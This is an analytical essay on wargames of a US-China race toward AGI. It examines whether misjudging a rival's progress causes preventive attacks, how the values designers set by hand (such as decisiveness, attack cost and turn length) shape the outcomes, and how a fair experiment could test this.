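Breakwater is the RAND game that deals most directly with preventive action. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes it as a game about cyber or military attacks on parts of a competitor's AI industry, intended to gain a lead or to stop the competitor from reaching AGI first. The researchers want to know when competitors might resort to such attacks, what makes the competition more or less stable, and how beliefs about the course and timing of AI development affect strategy and the willingness to take risks.

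The last of these questions is close to the question of misjudging a rival, but broader. A player may attack because he believes, correctly, that AGI is only a year away. Or he may be wrong about how soon anyone, including his own side, will reach AGI, but right that his rival is slightly ahead. To show that misjudging a rival leads to preventive attacks, the researchers would need to compare players' beliefs about the rival with its actual progress in the game. RAND presents its first findings as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. Later games can test them, but they don't measure how often a state would attack.

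RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes an earlier game about how AGI might change relations between states. The game explores the decisions of national leaders who must bring AGI into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. Misjudging a rival could be one of those problems, but it covers much more than a race to be first.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has also run tabletop exercises. It drew on about 25 of them, and on comments from more than 100 people, to write a scenario of a rapid race to develop advanced AI. The exercises are useful for illustrating how a race might unfold, but the writers chose which ideas to keep, so an attack or a standoff in the scenario is not the recorded result of a game.

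### How many escalations involved a mistake?

Sorting the reported escalations by what the players knew leaves few that could support the idea that misestimation causes escalation:

| Game | Step | What the players knew | Mistake about a rival's progress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | The runner-up attacks the leader | They had discovered the leader's project | None reported |
| Intelligence Rising | A team attacks after a late discovery of theft | They learned of the theft before attacking | Yes, but they had already discovered it |
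| Intelligence Rising | Conflict follows a broken agreement | One party had secretly cheated | Possible |
| Intelligence Rising | China invades Taiwan | Taiwan made the most important chips | None reported |
| Intelligence Rising in Paris | The US team blocks chip exports | The moderator told them it had raised the risk of invasion | None reported |
| Two Moonshots | Advisers propose countering China's progress | The scenario gave them an intelligence report | No true figure to compare |
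| Societal Warfare | China attacks AI infrastructure | The writers had scripted the attack | No |

Only the thefts clearly involve a false estimate of a rival's progress, though a few of the broken agreements may too. The games show that such errors arise easily when teams can hide their work, but without a count of the thefts and broken agreements, we can't tell how often the errors lead to conflict or whether a correct estimate would have prevented it. There is better evidence that players will attack a rival whose progress they have judged correctly, though this too comes mostly from the facilitators' recollections.

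Intelligence Rising could provide much better evidence if the facilitator privately asked every team, at the start of each turn, what level it thinks its rivals have reached. This would be a small addition, because the facilitator already tracks each team's real progress and sometimes asks teams in secret whether they will keep an agreement. If Alphabet wrote that Tencent was at the second level when its recorded level was the third, the facilitator would know how large the error was and when it was made, before anyone acted on it. The facilitator would also have a record of errors from games that ended peacefully, which facilitators are less likely to remember.

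Asking teams to write down an estimate every turn might change how they play, since they may start spying to improve their estimates. Facilitators could check for this by asking only half the groups and comparing how often each half spies.

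## Which hand-set assumptions limit what carries over from wargames to AI races?

A wargame of an AI race could show when players misjudge a rival if facilitators asked each team for its estimates every turn. What the players then did would still depend partly on numbers and rules the designers chose. Designers of military games can take many of these from past wars, but nobody has yet finished a race to AGI, so designers of AI games have to guess more of them. The simplest way to find out how much a guess matters is to change it and play again.

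### One invasion under several sets of assumptions

Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) did this in *The First Battle of the Next War* with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan set in 2026. They ran their game 24 times for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. For each uncertain point they chose the answer they thought most likely, and for many they also chose a plausible alternative. They identified 25 points with two possible answers each, which gives 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million, possible scenarios. They could play very few of these, so they varied the assumptions that seemed most uncertain or most important.

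One of these concerned whether an American cruise missile, the JASSM-ER, could hit a moving ship. The United States would have about 3,650 of them in 2026, but only about 450 of a related missile designed to sink ships. Public documents did not make clear whether the JASSM-ER could do this. Cancian and colleagues assumed at first that it could, and then that it couldn't.

| Assumptions | Games | Result | Chinese battalions ashore at the end (average) |
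|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely values | 3 | Two clear Chinese defeats, one stalemate leaning against China | 30 |
| More favourable to China | 18 or 19 | Three clear Chinese defeats, the rest mostly stalemates | 43 |
| Less favourable to China | 2 | Two quick Chinese defeats | 22 |
| No country helps Taiwan | 1 | Chinese victory after ten weeks | 165 |

Cancian and colleagues give both 18 and 19 as the number of games in the second row. In all of these games, the JASSM-ER could not hit ships, and most also changed several other assumptions. The three that changed nothing else produced one clear Chinese defeat and two stalemates leaning against China. That is one defeat fewer than with the most likely values, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

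The players' choices also had a large effect. American aircraft losses in the second group of games ranged from 90 to 774, mainly because some teams rushed aircraft to bases near Taiwan while others were more cautious.

The broad result held up better than the details. China never won outright when the United States fought from bases in Japan, although three games were leaning China's way when they stopped. Cancian and colleagues had to write a special scenario to find out what would let China beat both Taiwan and the United States. In it, Japan stayed neutral and American bombers could not take part. By contrast, The National Interest's *U.S.-China War over Taiwan* notes that the American armed forces' own games tend to end in American defeat.

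These games provide little evidence about escalation because the designers decided how far the war could spread. China always invaded, Taiwan always resisted, and a rule settled whether American forces could strike the Chinese mainland. CSIS's *Lights Out?* describes 26 later games about a Chinese blockade. For 21 of them, CSIS (2025) set each side's level of escalation in advance, from a blockade by Chinese coast guards and other non-military forces to a wider war. That is a sensible way to study combat at each level, but it can't show how often a blockade would escalate into a war.

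### The choices one at a time

Designers of an AI game face at least nine choices that can affect escalation.

| Choice | Effect on escalation | Help from military history | Help from AI evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting strengths | A narrow lead encourages haste, and a severe shortage encourages desperate steps | Good for equipment, poor for morale | Fair for released models, poor for secret ones |
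| Loss or progress rates | Faster change makes waiting more dangerous | Fair, if the figures come from combat | Fair for the recent past |
| Quality of reports | A consistent error can prompt an attack or prevent one | Fair, from wartime claims checked later | Poor, because nobody has the true figures |
| Winner's prize | A larger prize justifies more risk | Poor | None, because nobody has won |
| Menu of actions | Players can't take steps that the menu leaves out | Good for familiar weapons | Fair for export controls, poor for sabotage |
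| Turn length | Long turns delay the discovery of mistakes | Good, from the speed of ships and armies | Fair, from the time between releases |
| Deadline | A side that is losing may gamble | Fair, from seasons and ultimatums | None, because nobody knows the date |
| Number of actors | More rivals can start a conflict, but beating one gains less | Fair, though allies are hard to predict | Fair for developers, poor for governments |
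| End condition | An early finish hides retaliation | Fair, from the length of past wars | Poor, because AGI has no agreed definition |

The opening position can determine part of the result. In the CSIS game, the United States usually began with two aircraft carriers near Okinawa to deter China. They were within range of Chinese missiles, and the United States lost two carriers in every game with the most likely assumptions. Cancian and colleagues called U.S. naval losses partly an artifact of this deployment. Likewise, an AI game may produce more haste if the rivals start two months apart than if they start a year apart. Designers can base the starting gap on the measured lag of Chinese models, but outsiders can measure that lag only for models they can test.

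Loss rates are easy to get wrong even for tested weapons. Before the AIM-9J air-to-air missile entered service in Vietnam, US Air Force tests predicted a 92 percent hit rate, but in combat it hit 13 percent of the time. Cancian and colleagues therefore preferred combat records where they could find them. Their rules for ship defences still let through only about 7 percent of supersonic anti-ship missiles, although missiles had hit 27 percent of the time in past attacks on ships that were alert and defending themselves. They also tested a rate of 25 percent, which would mean about 24 hits instead of seven in an attack by 96 missiles.

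Combat records can also correct a mistaken view of the enemy. Before the 1991 Gulf War, classified models predicted 20,000 to 30,000 casualties. The modellers had accurate figures for the weapons but assumed that Iraqi troops would fight as well as Soviet ones. Outside analysts drew on Israel's 1967 war against its Arab neighbours and predicted fewer casualties.

An AI game needs a rate of progress instead of a loss rate. A rival that is ten months behind will catch up in ten months if it advances twice as fast as the leader, but will need 40 if it advances only 25 percent faster. A designer who chooses the faster rate gives the leader a much stronger reason to consider sabotage. Past test scores can guide the choice if progress continues at a similar pace, but they can't show how much faster a developer would advance once AI did most of its research.

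Wartime records provide some figures for how accurate reports were, such as the inflated claims of enemy losses from the Battle of Britain and Formosa. But historians remember these cases because the errors were so large, so a designer who treated them as typical would overstate how inaccurate reports usually are. AI researchers have no comparable set of old estimates to check against the truth.

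Players also receive instructions. In Azure Dragon, the control team gave both sides guidance as well as situation reports at the start of each turn, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026). An instruction to settle a dispute was enough to turn League and Dawson's game nuclear, so a researcher studying the effect of the reports has to keep the guidance the same in every game.

Cancian and colleagues kept the players' options realistic by allowing only capabilities that countries had demonstrated or had firm plans to acquire. This ruled out many of the players' more imaginative ideas for cyberattacks and special operations. A game about AGI can't follow the same rule, because nobody has demonstrated AGI. Its designers have to assume what the technology can do, and if they assume it lets the winner disarm every rival, they also give those rivals a reason to attack first.

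The CSIS game used turns of three and a half days so that players could fight several weeks of war in one day of play. Players had to give orders for the whole turn and could not change them after losses on the turn's first day. Intelligence Rising uses turns of two years, several times as long as the measured gap between Chinese and American models. In a real race, a developer could lose its lead and regain it within two years, with each side reacting to the other.

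Payne's games suggest that a deadline can make some players far more aggressive, though his scenarios also differed in other ways. Wars have real deadlines that a designer can look up, such as the onset of winter, but RAND chose the 12 months that its Two Moonshots scenario allowed for China's programme.

The end condition can change which side appears to be winning. Most of the CSIS games stopped after about three weeks of war. In the game where Taiwan fought alone, China had taken two southern cities by then and reached the capital seven weeks later. If that game had also stopped after three weeks, it would have looked like a stalemate leaning towards China. Similarly, an AI game that ends when one team deploys AGI would leave out any response from the other teams.

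More teams make a game harder to interpret. Lytwyn advised designers of escalation games to add a third team only if it served the research question, and otherwise to let the control team play the other countries. That works when allies' decisions have little effect on the outcome. In the CSIS game, however, Japan's decision about its bases mattered more than almost anything else, and the designers made that decision themselves. Designers of an AI game would have to decide whether a government would seize control of a private developer, which no government has yet done in a race of this kind.

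### When the same error leads to an attack

The contest formula shows how much such choices can matter. In the earlier example, a state of strength 10 attacked a rival of strength 6 because its analysts put the rival at 9. The state attacks whenever the cost, as a share of the value of winning, is less than the gain, which is the amount by which the attack raises its chance of winning. In this table the error stays the same and one of the designer's choices changes at a time, such as the race's decisiveness, m:

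| Version | Gain from attacking, true figure | Gain from attacking, false belief | Cost | Does the state attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example, m = 2 | 0.265 | 0.448 | 0.35 | Only because of the error |
| m = 1 | 0.375 | 0.474 | 0.35 | Yes, with either figure |
| m = 4 | 0.115 | 0.396 | 0.35 | Only because of the error |
| m = 8 | 0.017 | 0.301 | 0.35 | No |
| Attack costs 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.448 | 0.50 | No |
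| Prize worth twice as much | 0.265 | 0.448 | 0.175 | Yes, with either figure |
| Attack works three times in four | 0.199 | 0.336 | 0.35 | No |
| Another rival of strength 6 | 0.154 | 0.274 | 0.35 | No |

If m is 1, luck matters so much that the state has a good chance of losing even to a much weaker rival. It would attack even if it knew the rival's true strength, so better intelligence would not help. If m is 8, a small lead makes the state feel fairly safe, even when it thinks its rival is close behind. If attacking subtracts 0.35 from the state's payoff, misjudging the rival changes the decision only when m is between about 1.2 and 5.9.

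That range depends on the cost of the attack. If the attack costs 0.2, the error matters when m is between about 2.7 and 13. If it costs 0.45, the range is about 0.4 to 1.9. At 0.5, the error never leads to an attack, because the state believes it is ahead and so puts its chance of losing below one half.

The size of the error is also a choice. If the analysts put the rival's strength at 12 instead of 9, the state would think it was behind. It would estimate its chance of losing at 0.55 if m was 1 and 0.67 if m was 4, so it would attack even at a cost of 0.5. The direction of the error matters too. If the rival's actual strength was 9 and the analysts put it at 6, the error in the original version would prevent an attack that the correct figure would justify.

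A designer could therefore make the same mistake look harmless or disastrous by choosing different values that might each seem reasonable. Wargames seldom state a value for m or for how much an attacker loses by attacking, but facilitators make similar assumptions in their rulings. For example, a facilitator who rules that sabotage delays a rival by two years and provokes only a diplomatic protest is assuming that sabotage is effective and does the attacker little harm. Nobody has measured either quantity in a real AI race.

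### Checking a game against real events

Researchers validate a wargame by comparing its rules or results with what happens in the world, which is easier for some rules than for others. Ruzic (2026), in *The wargaming signalling paradox*, argues that designers can model physical combat fairly well because they have centuries of military records and plenty of test data, but that they have much less evidence for modelling a population's will to resist or the unity of an alliance. He thinks Russia's planners misjudged both before invading Ukraine in 2022. Their models of combat may have been accurate, but they assumed that Ukraine's government would collapse and the West would hesitate.

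His other example is a 2025 simulation from the Beijing Institute of Technology, in which 27 drones had a better than 90 percent chance of destroying forces protected by air defences like Taiwan's. The researchers set a 20 percent chance that jamming would destroy a drone and a 10 percent chance that machine guns would. The defenders followed fixed rules and could not adapt. If each drone faced both dangers once, about 19 of the 27 would get through on average. If both chances were twice as high, about 13 would. Running the simulation thousands of times would not show which pair of chances is closer to the truth.

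Ruzic, who works for the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, relied on public sources, so he could not tell whether classified Chinese models have the same weakness. His distinction still matters for AI races, because a race to AGI depends heavily on fear, trust and the willingness to attack, which are the hardest things to estimate from past records.

Designers could still validate parts of an AI game. They could write down the rate of progress they assume, then compare it with the models that developers release over the next year. They could also compare a team's response to new export controls with how the Chinese government and Chinese companies have responded to real ones. These checks would show whether the game is wrong about ordinary events, though not how a government would react to a rival on the verge of AGI.

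### What a game can offer without predicting

Many wargamers would say that this asks too much of a game. Cancian and colleagues wanted to see what tended to happen under stated assumptions. They did not claim to predict a war, and they warned readers not to treat the losses in any one game as a forecast. A game can also expose the reasoning behind a decision. When two teams have to act against each other and deal with the consequences, they reveal trade-offs that a written plan can leave vague.

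Players also find facts and options that the designers missed. Some CSIS players who had served in the Pacific pointed out that the United States always keeps submarines in the Philippine Sea, so the designers added them. Others tried strategies the designers had not considered. Thomas Schelling, an American scholar of nuclear strategy whom Lytwyn quotes, observed that during a game people discover ideas and arguments that "do not in any way depend on the game". An official who realises that her government has no plan for a stolen AI model has learned something useful, even if the scenario was unrealistic.

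This is a good defence of using games to raise questions, but it does not support claims about how often something would happen. Designers sometimes make such claims anyway. Cancian and colleagues, for example, forecast that China would be unlikely to succeed in 2026 if four conditions held. A finding that misjudged strength makes rivals in an AI race more likely to attack would also be a claim about frequency, so it would need a different kind of evidence.

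### A fair test

Researchers could adapt the test proposed earlier for Blue and Red to an AI race, keeping the rival's real strength the same and changing only the reports. One team's developer would be ten months ahead in every game, but its reports would randomly put the lead at four, ten or 16 months. A report of four months would overestimate the rival, and a report of 16 would underestimate it. The teams would know from the start that reports may be wrong. The prize, the menu, the length of turns, the deadline, the number of teams and the end condition would stay the same.

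The control team would have to calculate every result from the true lead. Canyon's *Diagnosing Strategic Miscalculation with Epistemic Wargaming* proposes a similar rule for games about territorial disputes and other rivalry short of war. Each game has one real state of affairs, which adjudicators may not change to fit what a team believes. They also record how each belief led to an action and each action to a result, so others can check their reasoning. Between rounds, they tell the teams what happened but not whether their beliefs were right.

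Canyon's players also state their beliefs, and how confident they are, before they act. In an AI game, recording the same information would show whether teams given a false report believed it. If they ignored it and guessed the right figure, the test would provide no evidence about misjudgement.

Canyon uses his own method to look for a different mistake. He thinks senior officials often judge each event correctly but concentrate on the wrong contest. For example, they may focus on confrontations between ships while a rival quietly gains control of a sea through automated patrols. His evidence is his own experience of running such games, in which the designers decide which contest is decisive. But the same mistake could happen in an AI race if both sides watched test scores while the outcome depended on something else, such as electricity supply.

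The researchers would compare how often teams turned to sabotage or other attacks under each kind of report, and how many months of safety testing they gave up. If teams attacked in 20 percent of games with accurate reports and 40 percent of games with reports that overestimated the rival, the researchers would need about 80 games with each kind of report for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Testing three kinds of report would take about 240 games, while the designers of Intelligence Rising ran 43 in four years.

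A shorter game would help, and language models could play many more rounds than people, though their choices might differ from those of officials. The researchers would also have to repeat the comparison with other hand-set values, because in the contest example an error can matter at one cost of attack and not at another. Testing two costs of attack and two levels of decisiveness would make four settings and raise the total to about 960 games. If overestimating the rival led to more attacks in all four, the result would not depend on one designer's choice of those two values. If it did so in only one, they would have found a condition under which the error is dangerous, but would still need evidence that real AI races meet it.
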